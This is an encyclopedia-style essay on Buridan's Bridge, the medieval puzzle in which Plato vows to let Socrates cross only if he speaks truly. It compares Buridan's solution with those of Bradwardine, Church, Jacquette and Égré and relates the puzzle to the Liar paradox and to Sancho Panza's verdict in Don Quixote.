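# Buridan's Bridge: Socrates, Plato and a Vow That Cannot Be Kept

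## The puzzle and its likeness to the Liar

Buridan's Bridge is a logical puzzle about a promise. A man who guards a bridge swears to let a traveller cross if the next thing the traveller says is true, and to throw him in the water if it is false. The traveller answers, "You will throw me in the water", and the guard cannot keep his word whatever he does. The puzzle is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century logician who wrote the version philosophers usually discuss. He probably did not invent it. Égré (2022), in *Truth and Falsity in Buridan's Bridge*, points to a version by the Oxford logician Thomas Bradwardine that most scholars think is earlier. Cervantes later used the puzzle in the second part of *Don Quixote* (1615).

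Buridan (about 1300 to about 1360) spent his whole career in the arts faculty at Paris, teaching logic and Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Buridan*, a man of his ability would normally have moved on to law, medicine or theology. He served twice as rector of the university and wrote a logic textbook, the *Summulae de dialectica*, that became popular at Paris and at the new universities of Heidelberg, Prague and Vienna. His *Sophismata*, a collection of puzzles with solutions, is part of the same project as the *Summulae*.

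A sophism in this sense is a sentence, and the word implies no trickery. Some sophisms are odd in themselves, such as "This dog is your father". Others are puzzling only in a stated situation, which the logicians called a *casus*. The bridge puzzle is of this second kind, because "You will throw me in the water" is an ordinary sentence that becomes puzzling only in light of Plato's promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sophismata*, a master would set out the arguments on each side, give his own solution and then answer the arguments against it. The exercise trained students and tested the limits of theories.

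The eighth and last chapter of Buridan's *Sophismata* contains twenty sophisms under the title "On self-referential propositions". The eleventh, "I say something false", is the Liar, the best-known paradox about truth. The bridge is the seventeenth, in a group of puzzles about knowing, doubting, wanting and cursing that modern commentators call pragmatic paradoxes.

### The vow and the contradiction

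In Buridan's story, Plato is master of the bridge and has enough soldiers to stop anyone from crossing without his permission. Socrates begs to cross until Plato loses his temper and swears that he will let Socrates cross if the first proposition Socrates utters is true, and throw him in the water if it is false. Socrates replies, "You will throw me in the water." The puzzle is what Plato should do to keep his promise.

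"Socrates" and "Plato" were stock names in medieval logic, like "Smith" and "Jones" in modern examples, and have nothing to do with the historical philosophers. The same pair appears throughout the chapter. In the eighth sophism Plato says something false, and in the nineteenth Socrates curses Plato.

If Plato throws Socrates in the water, Socrates' prediction comes true, and Plato breaks his vow to let a true speaker cross. If Plato lets him cross, the prediction is false, and Plato breaks his vow to throw a false speaker in. Sending Socrates home also breaks the vow, because the prediction is again false and Plato has not thrown him in.

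The same argument is short in symbols. Let p stand for "Plato throws Socrates in the water", c for "Plato lets Socrates cross", and T(b) for "the bridge sentence is true", the bridge sentence being Socrates' reply. There are four premises:

1. T(b) ↔ p. The bridge sentence is true if and only if Plato throws Socrates in.
2. T(b) → c. This is the promise to a true speaker.
3. ¬T(b) → p. This is the promise to a false speaker.
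4. c → ¬p. If Plato lets Socrates cross, he does not throw him in.

The single arrow is the material conditional, so "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. On this reading, Plato breaks a conditional promise only when its condition holds and he fails to do what he promised. Premises 2 and 4 give T(b) → ¬p, and premise 1 lets us replace T(b) with p, which gives p → ¬p. Premise 3 becomes ¬p → p in the same way. Together they give p ↔ ¬p, so to keep the vow, Plato would have to throw Socrates in if and only if he does not throw him in.

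| What Plato does | Bridge sentence | Promise to let a true speaker cross | Promise to throw in a false speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws Socrates in | True | Broken | Kept, since Socrates did not speak falsely |
| Lets Socrates cross | False | Kept, since Socrates did not speak truly | Broken |

Premise 1 rests on the transparency of truth, the principle that a sentence and the statement that it is true can each be inferred from the other. By this principle, "You will throw me in the water" was true if and only if Plato throws Socrates in. One of the rival solutions involves denying part of the principle, even though it seems obvious.

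The argument also assumes that Socrates uttered the bridge sentence, and that it was the first thing he uttered. Égré makes this a separate premise because he writes the vow as a general rule for any speaker and any sentence, and the rule leads to a contradiction only for certain sentences. If Socrates had said that a man is an animal, Plato would just have had to let him cross. Clark (2012) remarks in *Paradoxes from A to Z* that one would expect Plato's only difficulty to be finding out whether Socrates had spoken truly. Égré also shows that the derivation doesn't need the future tense, because the contradiction still follows when it is deleted from both the vow and the bridge sentence.

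That leaves premise 4, the easiest one to make fun of. *Buridan's bridge, which makes an ass out of Socrates*, a post on the website Paradox of the day, suggests that Plato let Socrates walk across and then throw him in from the far side. This works. Socrates spoke truly and crossed, so Plato kept his first promise, and the second never applied. The puzzle therefore needs crossing and being thrown in to exclude each other, as Buridan clearly meant them to. The post also suggests that Plato stand back while his soldiers throw Socrates in, but this fails. If "you" means Plato alone, Socrates spoke falsely and Plato has broken his vow to throw him in himself. If "you" includes the soldiers, Socrates spoke truly and should have been allowed to cross.

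### Why it takes two promises

Either half of the vow would be easy to keep on its own. A material conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so p → ¬p, though it looks like a contradiction, rules out only p. Likewise, ¬p → p rules out only ¬p.

If Plato had promised only to throw in a false speaker, the only way to keep his word would be to throw Socrates in. Socrates would then have spoken truly, so the promise would not apply to him. If Plato had promised only to let a true speaker cross, he could keep his word by not throwing Socrates in. The contradiction arises when Plato makes both promises, because each forbids the act that would satisfy the other.

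To produce the paradox, the vow must promise both that those who speak truly will cross and that those who lie will be thrown in the water. A retelling can easily lose one of these halves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Insolubles* describes a landowner who decrees that only those who speak truly may cross his bridge, and that those who lie will be thrown in the water. Taken literally, this decree is not paradoxical, because it does not oblige him to let every true speaker cross. He can throw Socrates in and admit that Socrates was right without breaking the decree.

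The crocodile dilemma, an ancient forerunner of the bridge puzzle, needs the same care. In the usual telling, a crocodile steals a baby and promises to return it if the mother correctly predicts whether he will eat it. She says he will. If he promised nothing else, he can return the baby without breaking his word, because her prediction is then wrong and he never said what he would do after a wrong prediction. He is trapped only if he also swore to eat the baby if she was wrong.

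The story comes from Lucian's *Vitarum auctio*, a second-century satire in which philosophers are auctioned. A Stoic puts the case to a buyer to show what his logic can do. Lucian's crocodile asks the father what it *intends* to do about giving the child back, which spoils the puzzle, according to a note to an English translation. The crocodile already has an intention, and the father can guess it. He can say "You had made up your mind to keep him", be right, and get the child back, because his answer remains true of what the crocodile had decided. The bridge sentence is about what Plato will do, so Plato has no such way out. Lucian attributes the dilemma to Chrysippus, a Stoic logician of the third century BC, and Clark reports that people have traced the bridge puzzle itself back to him.

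### Two other replies

Suppose Socrates had said "You will let me cross". If Plato lets him cross, the statement is true, and Plato has kept his promise to let a true speaker cross. If Plato throws him in, the statement is false, and Plato has kept his promise to throw a false speaker in. Either act is consistent with the vow, so Plato can choose.

This case is related to the bridge roughly as the Truth-teller, "This sentence itself is true", is related to the Liar. The Truth-teller can be called either true or false without contradiction. Eldridge-Smith, in *Defusing a Paradox to a Hypodox*, uses "hypodox" for something that our principles leave undecided in this way, whereas in a paradox they lead to incompatible answers. The likeness is imperfect because Plato settles whether "You will let me cross" is true as soon as he acts, while nothing seems to settle whether the Truth-teller is true.

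Clark has found a reply that serves Socrates better. Socrates claims that one of two things holds: either he is speaking falsely and Plato will throw him in, or he is speaking truly and Plato will not throw him in. If this claim is true, the first alternative fails, so the second must hold and Socrates stays dry. If the claim is false, both alternatives fail. Since Socrates is then speaking falsely, the first can fail only because Plato does not throw him in. Clark concludes that an honourable Plato will leave Socrates dry either way.

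A defender of Plato might suspect a trick here, as other readers have, and the second case needs another look.

Plato can keep his vow only by letting Socrates cross. If he does, he has kept the vow if the claim is true and broken it if the claim is false, since he promised to throw in a false speaker. Either truth value is consistent, because with Socrates across, the claim behaves like the Truth-teller. If Plato throws Socrates in, the claim becomes a Liar, true if false and false if true, and Plato cannot consistently maintain that he kept his word.

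Still, the argument is suspicious, because Clark's two cases never use the vow. If they prove that Socrates stays dry, they prove it even if Plato has sworn nothing, yet Socrates cannot stop Plato from throwing him in just by uttering a sentence. The trouble comes from the way the claim refers to its own truth. Medieval logicians knew a similar case, "If this conditional is true then a man is an ass", which seems to prove that a man is an ass.

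### The Liar

The main difference between the Liar and the bridge sentence is that only the Liar refers to its own truth. Suppose someone says "I am saying something false" and nothing else. If he is speaking truly, things are as he says, so he is speaking falsely. If he is speaking falsely, things are as he says, so he is speaking truly. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". Transparency alone gives T(L) ↔ ¬T(L). Medieval logicians called the Liar and its relatives insolubles, meaning that they were hard to solve, not impossible.

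The bridge sentence leads to the same problem as the Liar, but less directly. As Égré points out, once we grant the vow and that Socrates spoke, "Plato will throw Socrates in" and "the bridge sentence is not true" each follow from the other. Under the vow, Socrates's prediction therefore amounts to saying "What I am now saying is not true". Socrates talks only about Plato, himself and the water, but Plato brings in truth by making his own conduct depend on whether Socrates's sentence is true.

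The puzzle more closely resembles a pair of statements that Buridan also discusses. Socrates says "What Plato is saying is false", and Plato says "What Socrates is saying is true". Neither man talks about his own statement, yet together they produce a contradiction. At the bridge, Plato makes a promise instead, so his action depends on whether what Socrates says is true, which in turn depends on Plato's action.

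Two medieval solutions to the Liar therefore help little with the bridge. Some early writers held that a person who utters an insoluble is not saying anything. That is hard to believe of "You will throw me in the water", since anyone on the bank can see whether it comes true. Others, including William of Ockham, held that a term cannot stand for the sentence in which it occurs, at least where paradox would result. This rule does not apply to the bridge sentence, which has no term that stands for a sentence. Buridan did not favour such bans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people can and do utter self-referential propositions, and that logicians should explain what happens when they do.

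The bridge puzzle has a way out that the Liar lacks, because its contradiction depends on the premise that Plato keeps his vow, and people often fail to keep vows. The Liar's contradiction needs only the sentence and some very basic principles about truth. Clark therefore calls the bridge puzzle "the most superficial of paradoxes", if it is one at all, and treats it as an unusual case of an oath that nobody could fulfil, for logical reasons. Buridan also blamed the vow, which he judged to be false.

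## Buridan's solution: the vow is false

Buridan asks whether Socrates's sentence is true or false, whether Plato's vow is true or false, and what Plato must do to keep his promise. He answers that the sentence is either true or false but nobody can yet know which, that the vow is false, and that Plato does not have to keep it. The last question is partly ethical, while the first two are logical, and Buridan needs his answer about the sentence to conclude that the vow is false.

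### The bridge sentence

The bridge sentence is a future contingent, a statement about a future event that may or may not happen. In the translation quoted by Paradox of the day, Buridan writes that he cannot know whether the sentence is true until he sees what happens, because it is "in the power of Plato to make it true or false". When Socrates speaks, his sentence is therefore neither determinately true nor determinately false. Égré points out that Buridan nevertheless says explicitly that Socrates has uttered a proposition that must be true or false.

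The background is Aristotle's example of a sea battle in *On Interpretation*. Necessarily, there either will or will not be a sea battle tomorrow, but neither outcome is necessary. Many readers have taken Aristotle to mean that such predictions are not yet true or false. In discussing the bridge, Buridan holds instead that either "Plato will throw Socrates in" or "Plato will not throw Socrates in" is already true, though nothing has yet settled which. If Plato later throws Socrates in, it turns out that Socrates spoke truly.

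*Paradox of the day* suggests that this answer removes the paradox, because a prediction about Plato's free choice has no truth value for the vow to depend on. But waiting does not help Plato, because once he acts, it becomes clear whether Socrates spoke truly, and Plato has broken whichever promise applied.

### The vow

Buridan answers that Plato's vow is not true. This sounds odd because we usually call promises kept or broken, not true or false. Égré deals with the oddity by reading "will" as a forecast. "I will let you cross" is then true if Plato lets Socrates cross and false if he doesn't, and a conditional built from such statements is also true or false. Calling the vow false means that Plato will not do everything he swore to do.

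Égré reconstructs Buridan's argument as a reductio ad absurdum. It assumes that the vow is true and derives a contradiction. Plato will either throw Socrates in or not, and in either case the steps that produced the paradox imply that he both does and does not. The vow is therefore false.

The contradiction shows only that the assumptions cannot all be true, so Buridan has to decide which one to give up. Socrates certainly spoke, and Plato cannot both let him cross and throw him in. Buridan accepts the transparency of truth in this case. He also says that Socrates's sentence must be true or false, and so accepts that Plato will either throw Socrates in or not. The only remaining assumption is Plato's vow, which Buridan rejects as false.

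We can call the vow false even though it is part of the story, because the story tells us only that Plato swears it, and people fail to do many things they swear to do. John Wyclif, who discussed the bridge in his *Summa insolubilium* around 1360, made a similar point. As Égré reports, Wyclif held that a tyrant does not make a universal statement true by decreeing it as a rule. Bradwardine assumed that the decree was true, so he had to look for the mistake elsewhere.

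If the vow is false, at least one of its two promises is false. Either Socrates speaks truly and Plato doesn't let him cross, or Socrates speaks falsely and Plato doesn't throw him in. The reductio proves that one of these things will happen, but which one depends on what Plato does. If he throws Socrates in, then Socrates spoke truly and should have been allowed to cross, whereas if Plato lets him cross or sends him home, what Socrates said was false and Plato should have thrown him in.

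Buridan can be sure that the vow is false while still unsure whether Socrates' sentence is true, because Plato can choose which promise to break but has to break one of them. Plato could easily have kept the vow if Socrates had said that a man is an animal, so Buridan traces the problem to Socrates' actual reply, because of which "Plato's promise has reference to itself". Plato has sworn to act according to whether a sentence is true, and that sentence is about how he will act.

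The argument also depends on what "if" means in the vow, and Buridan considers two readings. On the strict reading, a conditional cannot be true if its first part could be true while its second part is false. On the material reading, a conditional is true whenever both parts are true. Buridan argues that the material reading is enough for his purpose.

Buridan was right to prefer the material reading, because the strict reading would make the vow false too easily. Suppose Socrates had spoken an obvious truth and Plato had let him cross. On the strict reading, Plato's promise would still have been false, because he could have refused. Nearly every conditional promise would then be false, and the vow's falsity would have nothing to do with Socrates's clever reply. On the material reading, Plato's promise is true if he keeps it, but the vow at the bridge is still false. A conditional that is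 false on the material reading is also false on the strict one, so Buridan's conclusion holds either way.

### Church's exercise

The American logician Alonzo Church reached the same result in an exercise in his *Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (1956). He took the puzzle from *Don Quixote* and did not mention Buridan, whose solution he may not have known. Égré came across the exercise only after formalising Buridan's argument himself.

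In Cervantes's version, anyone who crosses the bridge must first swear where he is going and why, and the law condemns those who swear falsely to hang. A man swears that he is going to die on the gallows there. Let x stand for "the man crosses", h for "the man hangs", t for "the man swore truly" and o for "the officials obey the law". Church's three premises are then:

1. t ↔ (x ∧ h). The man swore truly if and only if he crosses and hangs.
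2. x. The man crosses.
3. o → (h ↔ (x ∧ ¬t)). If the officials obey the law, the man hangs if and only if he crosses and swore falsely.

Since the man does cross, we can drop x from the other two premises. Premise 1 becomes t ↔ h, so he swore truly if and only if he hangs. Suppose the officials obey the law. Premise 3 then gives h ↔ ¬t, so he hangs if and only if he swore falsely. Together these give the contradiction t ↔ ¬t, so the officials do not obey the law. Church writes the argument as one long tautology, from which the student can derive ¬o by supplying the three premises one at a time.

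Strictly, Church concludes that the officials do not obey the law, although Égré describes this conclusion as the same as Buridan's, that the law is false. Church's version has the advantage that the argument works even for someone who thinks laws and vows cannot be true or false.

Church also needs the premise that the man crosses. If he turns back, he swore falsely, but the law as Church writes it applies only to people who cross, so the officials can obey it by leaving him alone. Plato can't keep his vow that way, because he swore to throw a false speaker into the water whether or not the speaker crossed.

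### Was Buridan confused?

In his article *Buridan's Bridge* (1991), Dale Jacquette found "apparent semantic errors" in Buridan's analysis and complained that it "jumbles several things together". Ulatowski repeated the complaint in 2003. Égré thinks both were unfair to Buridan, partly because they relied on a faulty translation.

They used T. K. Scott's 1966 version of the *Sophismata*. In Scott's translation, Buridan says that Plato does not speak truly "since Socrates has *not* fulfilled the condition". This would be a strange argument, because a material conditional is true when its first part is false. If Socrates had failed to meet Plato's condition, Plato's promise would have been true. Jacquette reasonably concluded that Buridan had some unfamiliar theory of conditionals. But three later editions, by G. E. Hughes, Gyula Klima and Fabienne Pironet, lack the word "not". In Klima's translation,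 Plato did not say something true "since Socrates fulfilled the condition". Presumably this means that Socrates uttered a proposition, as the vow required, so one of the two promises applied to him. Égré credits an anonymous referee with spotting the mistake.

Ulatowski's other criticism, which does not depend on the stray "not", is that Buridan implicitly accepts a three-valued logic when he calls the bridge sentence a future contingent. Such a logic adds a third value, between true and false, for statements that are not yet either. The suggestion is natural, since Jan Łukasiewicz developed a logic of this kind in the twentieth century after thinking about Aristotle's sea battle.

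But Buridan says that the sentence must be true or false. Égré also quotes Perini-Santos, who finds no suggestion anywhere in Buridan's sophisms that a sentence may lack a truth value. Giving up bivalence would have been very unusual at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only medieval author known to have done so for insolubles is Roger Swyneshed, an English Benedictine of the 1330s, and he did so for just one kind of case.

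A third truth value would also have undermined Buridan's argument that the vow is false before Plato acts. In Łukasiewicz's logic, a conditional is true when its two parts have the same value. Until Plato acts, "Socrates speaks truly", "Socrates speaks falsely", "Plato lets Socrates cross" and "Plato throws Socrates in" would all have the middle value. Both of Plato's promises would then be true, and so would his vow. In Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, the vow would have the middle value.

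It is still fair to ask how a prediction can be true before anything has settled that it is. Buridan's word "determinately" mostly names this difficulty rather than removing it. But even if we reject his view of predictions, the sentence will be true or false once Plato acts, and Plato will then have broken one of his promises.

### Why the Liar is harder

Buridan also uses a reductio on the Liar, but there it does not resolve the paradox by itself. Let A be the sentence "A is false". Buridan accepts that if A is true, then it is false, and concludes by bivalence that A is false. He then has to block the inference from A's falsity back to its truth.

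To do this, he adds a condition for truth. *John Buridan on Self-Reference*, Freddoso's review of Hughes's edition, sets out two conditions that a simple sentence like "Socrates is sitting" must meet to be true. Its subject and predicate must stand for the same thing, which they do if Socrates is one of the people sitting. The sentence also implies "'Socrates is sitting' is true", and this second sentence must be true as well. Ordinarily a sentence that meets one condition also meets the other, so the second is easy to overlook. The Liar meets only the first. Its subject stands for A, and A is one of the things that are false. But the sentence it implies amounts to "A is true", and Buridan has already argued that A is false.

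A is therefore false, and its falsity does not make it true. This solution gives up half of the transparency principle, because we cannot always infer from a sentence that the sentence is true.

Buridan explained the Liar differently in the 1330s, when he held that every proposition signifies its own truth. The Liar then signifies that it is both true and false, and is false for that reason. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, he later objected that this would make every proposition a statement about language and would require special entities for whole propositions to signify. Klima (2006), in *Logic Without Truth*, explains that Buridan wanted to avoid such entities because he was a nominalist, who believed that the world contains only individual things with their individual qualities and quantities. On this view, Socrates exists, but the fact that Socrates is sitting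 is not an additional thing for a sentence to signify. An implied sentence is less troublesome, because sentences are individual things too.

Buridan also had a reason, unconnected with the Liar, to think that a sentence can correctly describe a situation without being true in it. He took a proposition to be a particular sentence that someone speaks, writes or thinks, so it exists at some times and not at others. "No proposition is negative" correctly describes a world without negative propositions. But it is negative, so it cannot exist in that world and therefore cannot be true there. This example gives Buridan only limited help with the Liar, because the Liar does exist in the situation it correctly describes.

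Freddoso objects that Buridan's treatment of the Liar begs the question. Buridan rejects the argument from A's falsity to its truth because A fails the second condition, and he thinks it fails because the usual arguments show that A is false. But his opponents reject those arguments, since they think they can prove that if A is false, it is also true. Buridan cannot answer them by assuming that A is false and not true.

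Freddoso also suggests a reply on Buridan's behalf. If Buridan's theory is the only one that preserves bivalence, perhaps he only has to show that it is consistent, without refuting his opponents. Freddoso sees some promise in this but doubts that bivalence for every well-formed sentence is worth so much. When Socrates says that Plato is speaking falsely and Plato says that Socrates is speaking truly, it may be more obvious that neither has expressed a proposition than that each sentence must be true or false. The reply also depends on the theory being consistent. Klima argues that it is not, although his postscript discusses an interpretation that might rescue it.

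None of this affects the bridge, where Buridan can keep transparency and reject the vow instead. The Liar seems to be true if it is false, but the vow can be false without also being true. If Plato throws Socrates in, then Socrates spoke truly, Plato broke his promise to let a true speaker cross, and no contradiction follows. Someone who thinks Buridan was wrong about the Liar can still agree with him that Plato's vow is false.

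## Solutions that do not reject the vow

Buridan blamed Plato for swearing something that could not come true. If Plato can keep his word, the mistake must lie elsewhere. Bradwardine, writing in the early 1320s, found it in the inference from what Socrates says to the claim that he spoke truly.

### Bradwardine: Socrates speaks falsely

In Bradwardine's version, all and only those who speak the truth will cross the bridge, and Socrates says "Socrates will not cross the bridge". If he crosses, he has spoken falsely and should not have crossed. If he does not cross, he seems to have spoken truly, so he should have crossed. Bradwardine accepts the first half of this argument but rejects the second, concluding that Socrates does not cross and that what he said is still false.

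This looks like a plain mistake, since Socrates said that he would not cross and he doesn't. Bradwardine's defence begins with his definition of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a proposition is true if it signifies only what is the case, and false if it signifies anything that is not. He also thought that a proposition signifies everything that follows from it, either unrestrictedly or "given how things are now", as the historian of logic Stephen Read translates the principle in *Theories of Paradox from Thomas Bradwardine to Paul of Venice*. For example, "Some man is running" signifies that a man is running, but also that there is a man and that there is a runner.

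The words "given how things are now" matter at the bridge. Under the rule, Socrates will stay on his side if and only if he does not speak truly. In these circumstances, "Socrates will not cross the bridge" therefore also signifies that Socrates's own sentence is not true. Bradwardine had a general proof that any sentence of this kind signifies its own truth as well. Applied to the bridge, it runs like this:

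1. The sentence signifies that Socrates will not cross and, because of the rule, that the sentence itself is not true.
2. Suppose it is not true. Then something it signifies fails to hold, so either the sentence is true after all or Socrates will cross.
3. That alternative follows from something the sentence signifies, so the sentence signifies the alternative too.
4. The sentence also signifies that Socrates will not cross, which leaves only the other possibility. So it signifies that it is true.

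If the sentence signifies other things as well, we can add them to "Socrates will not cross" without affecting the argument. The sentence now signifies both that it is true and that it is not. It cannot be both, so it is false. Because Socrates has spoken falsely, under the rule he must stay on his own side.

Scholars disagree about the principle behind step 3. Bradwardine wrote that a proposition signifies whatever follows from *it*, but the step needs the proposition to signify whatever follows from *what it signifies*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul Vincent Spade interpreted the principle differently and conceded that, on his interpretation, it does not support the proof. The proof does work on Read's interpretation, which is based on how Bradwardine uses the principle.

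Bradwardine's solution is attractive because it doesn't require Plato to break a promise. Plato should throw Socrates into the water. Socrates has spoken falsely, so Plato keeps the promise that applies, and his promise to let a true speaker cross doesn't apply. Bradwardine also keeps bivalence, allows sentences to refer to themselves, and treats the bridge exactly as he treats the Liar.

But he has to give up half of transparency. We can still infer from the truth of the bridge sentence that Plato throws Socrates in, but we can no longer infer from Plato's throwing him in that the sentence was true. If a bystander and Socrates both predict that Plato will throw Socrates in, the bystander speaks truly and Socrates speaks falsely. Bradwardine accepted the corresponding result for the Liar. His own statement that the Liar's speaker utters a falsehood was not about itself, so it did not have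 the extra meaning. This is easier to accept for the Liar, which is explicitly about its own falsity. Socrates talked about being thrown into the river, so once that happens he could fairly complain that he was right.

The extra meaning also depends on Bradwardine's assumption that the rule is true. If the guards are not going to follow the rule, "Socrates will not cross" need not imply anything about its own truth, and we have no reason to call it false when Socrates does not cross.

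Bradwardine's principle about signification was not popular even among logicians who learned from him. Read reports that John Dumbleton, another Oxford logician, objected that the principle makes every proposition signify that the first cause exists, since this is a necessary truth and necessary truths follow from every proposition. This would not make any true sentence false, since the added meaning is true, but it is a strange account of what "Some man is running" means.

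Bradwardine has another version in which less is at stake. Everyone gets a penny except those who say something false, and Socrates says that he will not get one. By the same reasoning, he speaks falsely and gets nothing. If he had kept quiet, he would have said nothing false and received the penny.

### Sancho Panza's two verdicts

In *Don Quixote*, the case comes before Sancho Panza, Don Quixote's squire, whom a duke has made governor of the "island" of Barataria as a joke. A stranger tells Sancho about a man who swears that he is going to die on the gallows by the bridge, a case Church later turned into an exercise. The four judges at the bridge cannot decide what to do. If they let the man go, he swore falsely and ought to hang, but if they hang him, he swore truly and ought to go free.

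Sancho first proposes that the judges let pass the part of the man that swore truly and hang the part that lied. The stranger objects that cutting the man in two would kill him, so the judges would not be carrying out the law. Sancho then replies that the arguments on the two sides balance exactly, "for if the truth saves him the falsehood equally condemns him". He concludes that the judges should let the man go, because it is better to do good than evil.

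Jacquette remarked that Cervantes was "evidently a better novelist than logician". Read, in his book *Thinking about Logic* (1995), took Sancho to be in effect setting the law aside, which would put him close to Buridan. Égré replies that Sancho never calls the law inoperable. Sancho, who has no theory of paradox to defend, assumes that the law holds, follows the argument to its end, and accepts that the man's oath is as true as it is false. Égré thinks we should take this seriously as evidence for dialetheism, the view that some statements are both true and false. Its best-known defender is Graham Priest.

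To show that the verdict can be made coherent, Égré uses three values: 1 for only true, 0 for only false, and ½ for both true and false. A statement counts as true if its value is at least ½. "The man will hang" gets ½, and so do its negation and the statement that he swore truly. "The man swore this oath" gets 1, since nobody doubts it. This leaves open how to evaluate "if".

One standard rule, due to Stephen Kleene, gives "if A then B" the value of B or the value of "not A", whichever is higher. Every step of the paradoxical argument then has a value of at least ½. But the argument repeatedly uses modus ponens, the inference from A and "if A then B" to B, and modus ponens is not valid under this rule. If A is ½ and B is 0, both premises count as true but the conclusion does not. Égré therefore suggests William Cooper's conditional, which takes the value of B when A is ½ or 1, and the value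 ½ when A is 0.

| Value of A | Value of B | "If A then B" (Kleene) | "If A then B" (Cooper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

With Cooper's conditional, modus ponens is valid, and so is the whole argument. Both halves of the law get ½, as in the second row, so the law is both true and false. The judges can point out that the man swore truly if they let him pass, or that he swore falsely if they hang him.

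The last row of the table causes a problem, however. Suppose an honest traveller swears truly and the judges let him pass. The threat to hang anyone who swears falsely then has a false antecedent, so it gets ½. Égré gives a conjunction the lowest value among its parts, so the law as a whole also gets ½. The law is therefore both true and false even when the judges have done what it requires, and its value no longer distinguishes the case at the gallows from an ordinary one. A different conditional might avoid this. Égré mentions that a modal conditional would also support modus ponens, and he says it is not obvious that Cooper's suits other self-referential paradoxes.

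### Jacquette: the vow does not cover this case

On Jacquette's reading, Plato swore what he would do if Socrates's sentence was true *simpliciter* (without qualification) and what he would do if it was false *simpliciter*. Given the vow, one can prove that the sentence is true if and only if it is false. Jacquette concludes that it is neither true simpliciter nor false simpliciter, so Plato has made no promise about it. He keeps his vow whether he lets Socrates cross or throws him in.

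Jacquette had a reason not to rely on the usual modern treatments of the Liar. Alfred Tarski, for example, arranged languages in a hierarchy and allowed a sentence to be called true only in a language above its own. This blocks the Liar, which applies "true" to itself. But the bridge sentence does not contain the word "true", so it can belong to the lowest language, with Plato's vow one level up, and the contradiction still follows. In a passage quoted in *Probation or Jail*, a retelling in which a suspect tells a prosecutor "I'll go to jail", Jacquette suggests that such devices might not resolve the problem, because it depends on Socrates's prediction about what Plato will do under the vow.

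To show that the vow leaves gaps, Jacquette asks what Plato would have to do if Socrates had said nothing, or had stated Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved the conjecture in 1991. Silence is a good example, because a silent Socrates has spoken neither truly nor falsely, so neither promise requires Plato to do anything. The conjecture is a weaker example, because a statement can be true or false without our knowing which. *Probation or Jail* instead uses the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when the page appeared in 2019. But if the hypothesis is true, Socrates speaks truly when he states it, and Plato must let him cross even if neither can prove it.

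An objection on the same page is that Plato cannot escape by doing nothing, because letting Socrates cross is already an act. That is right, but it does not weaken Jacquette's argument, in which Plato may either let Socrates cross or throw him into the water if neither promise applies.

A more serious question is whether Plato's vow was so narrow, since he said "if you speak truly" without adding "simpliciter". Jacquette admits that his solution requires Plato to agree that he meant the narrower sense. Égré gives this reading some independent support by distinguishing two levels of truth. A statement is strictly true if its value is 1, and tolerantly true if its value is at least ½. With Kleene's conditional, "if A then B" is tolerantly true exactly when B is at least tolerantly true whenever A is strictly true. So if Plato's promises need only be tolerantly true, they come very close to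 what Jacquette thought Plato meant: a speaker whose statement is strictly true will cross, and one whose statement is strictly false will get wet.

This also lets Égré combine the other solutions. The vow is not strictly true, as Buridan would insist, but it can still be tolerantly true, as Sancho assumed. In the associated logic, an argument is valid if strictly true premises guarantee a conclusion that is at least tolerantly true. Every classically valid argument remains valid, but we can no longer always chain arguments together, because the conclusion of one may be only tolerantly true while the next needs a strictly true premise. Many logicians would think this too much to give up to solve one puzzle, though Égré wants the same logic for the Liar and for vague words.

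Jacquette's idea has a medieval precedent in Richard Kilvington, an Oxford contemporary of Bradwardine. In the last of his forty-eight sophisms, Kilvington wrote that no insoluble is absolutely true or absolutely false, but each is true in a certain respect and false in a certain respect. Read explains in *The Calculators on the Insolubles* that Kilvington compared this with Aristotle's example of a captain who throws his cargo overboard to save his ship. In the abstract, the captain does not want to lose the cargo, but he chooses to in the circumstances.

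Bradwardine argued against solutions of this sort with the sentence "This proposition is not true in that sense", where "that sense" is the one in which the insoluble is supposed to be true. If the sentence is true in that sense, it isn't, and if it isn't, then it seems to be, since that is what it says. We can raise a similar objection to Jacquette by giving Plato a more careful vow. Suppose Plato swears to let Socrates cross if his sentence is true simpliciter, and otherwise, for whatever reason, to throw him in the water. This vow leaves no gap, so if the bridge sentence is not true simpliciter, Plato must throw Socrates in, and then it is hard to deny that Socrates was simply right. Jacquette's solution may help the Plato of Buridan's story, but it would not help a Plato who had made this vow.

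### Once Plato has acted

Even the narrower vow runs into trouble once Plato has acted. If he lets Socrates cross, Socrates' prediction that Plato would throw him in has turned out plainly false. That seems to be falsity simpliciter, so Plato should have thrown him in. If Plato throws him in, the prediction has turned out plainly true, and Plato should have let him cross. Sancho's verdict faces the same difficulty. Once the man has walked away from the gallows, it is hard to see how it could be even partly true that he was going to die there.

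Égré replies by distinguishing the value of the prediction when Socrates makes it from the value of the report after Plato acts. When Socrates speaks, events could continue in several ways, called histories. "Plato will throw Socrates in" has the value 1 if he does so in every history, 0 if he does so in none, and ½ if he does so in only some. Plato still has a choice, so the value is ½. Later, "Plato throws Socrates in" has the value 1 or 0, but this does not change the prediction's earlier value. If the vow concerns that earlier value, Plato can throw Socrates in or let him cross without breaking it.

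Égré acknowledges a drawback, which is that "Either Plato will throw Socrates in or he won't" is no longer strictly true, even though one or the other happens in every history. He works out the value of a disjunction from the values of its parts, and both parts here are ½, so the disjunction is ½ too. He needs this result, because Buridan's reductio starts from that disjunction and would otherwise show that the vow is just false.

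A further problem seems to me larger than the first. The bridge sentence now gets ½ because the future is open, not because of the paradox, so any prediction about an unsettled matter gets the same value. If a traveller tells Plato "It will rain here tomorrow", and rain is possible but not certain, he has spoken neither truly nor falsely simpliciter, and on Jacquette's reading Plato may throw him in even if it rains the next day. Most people who swore a vow like Plato's would expect to wait and see whether the traveller turned out to be right, and if Plato meant that, the objection stands.

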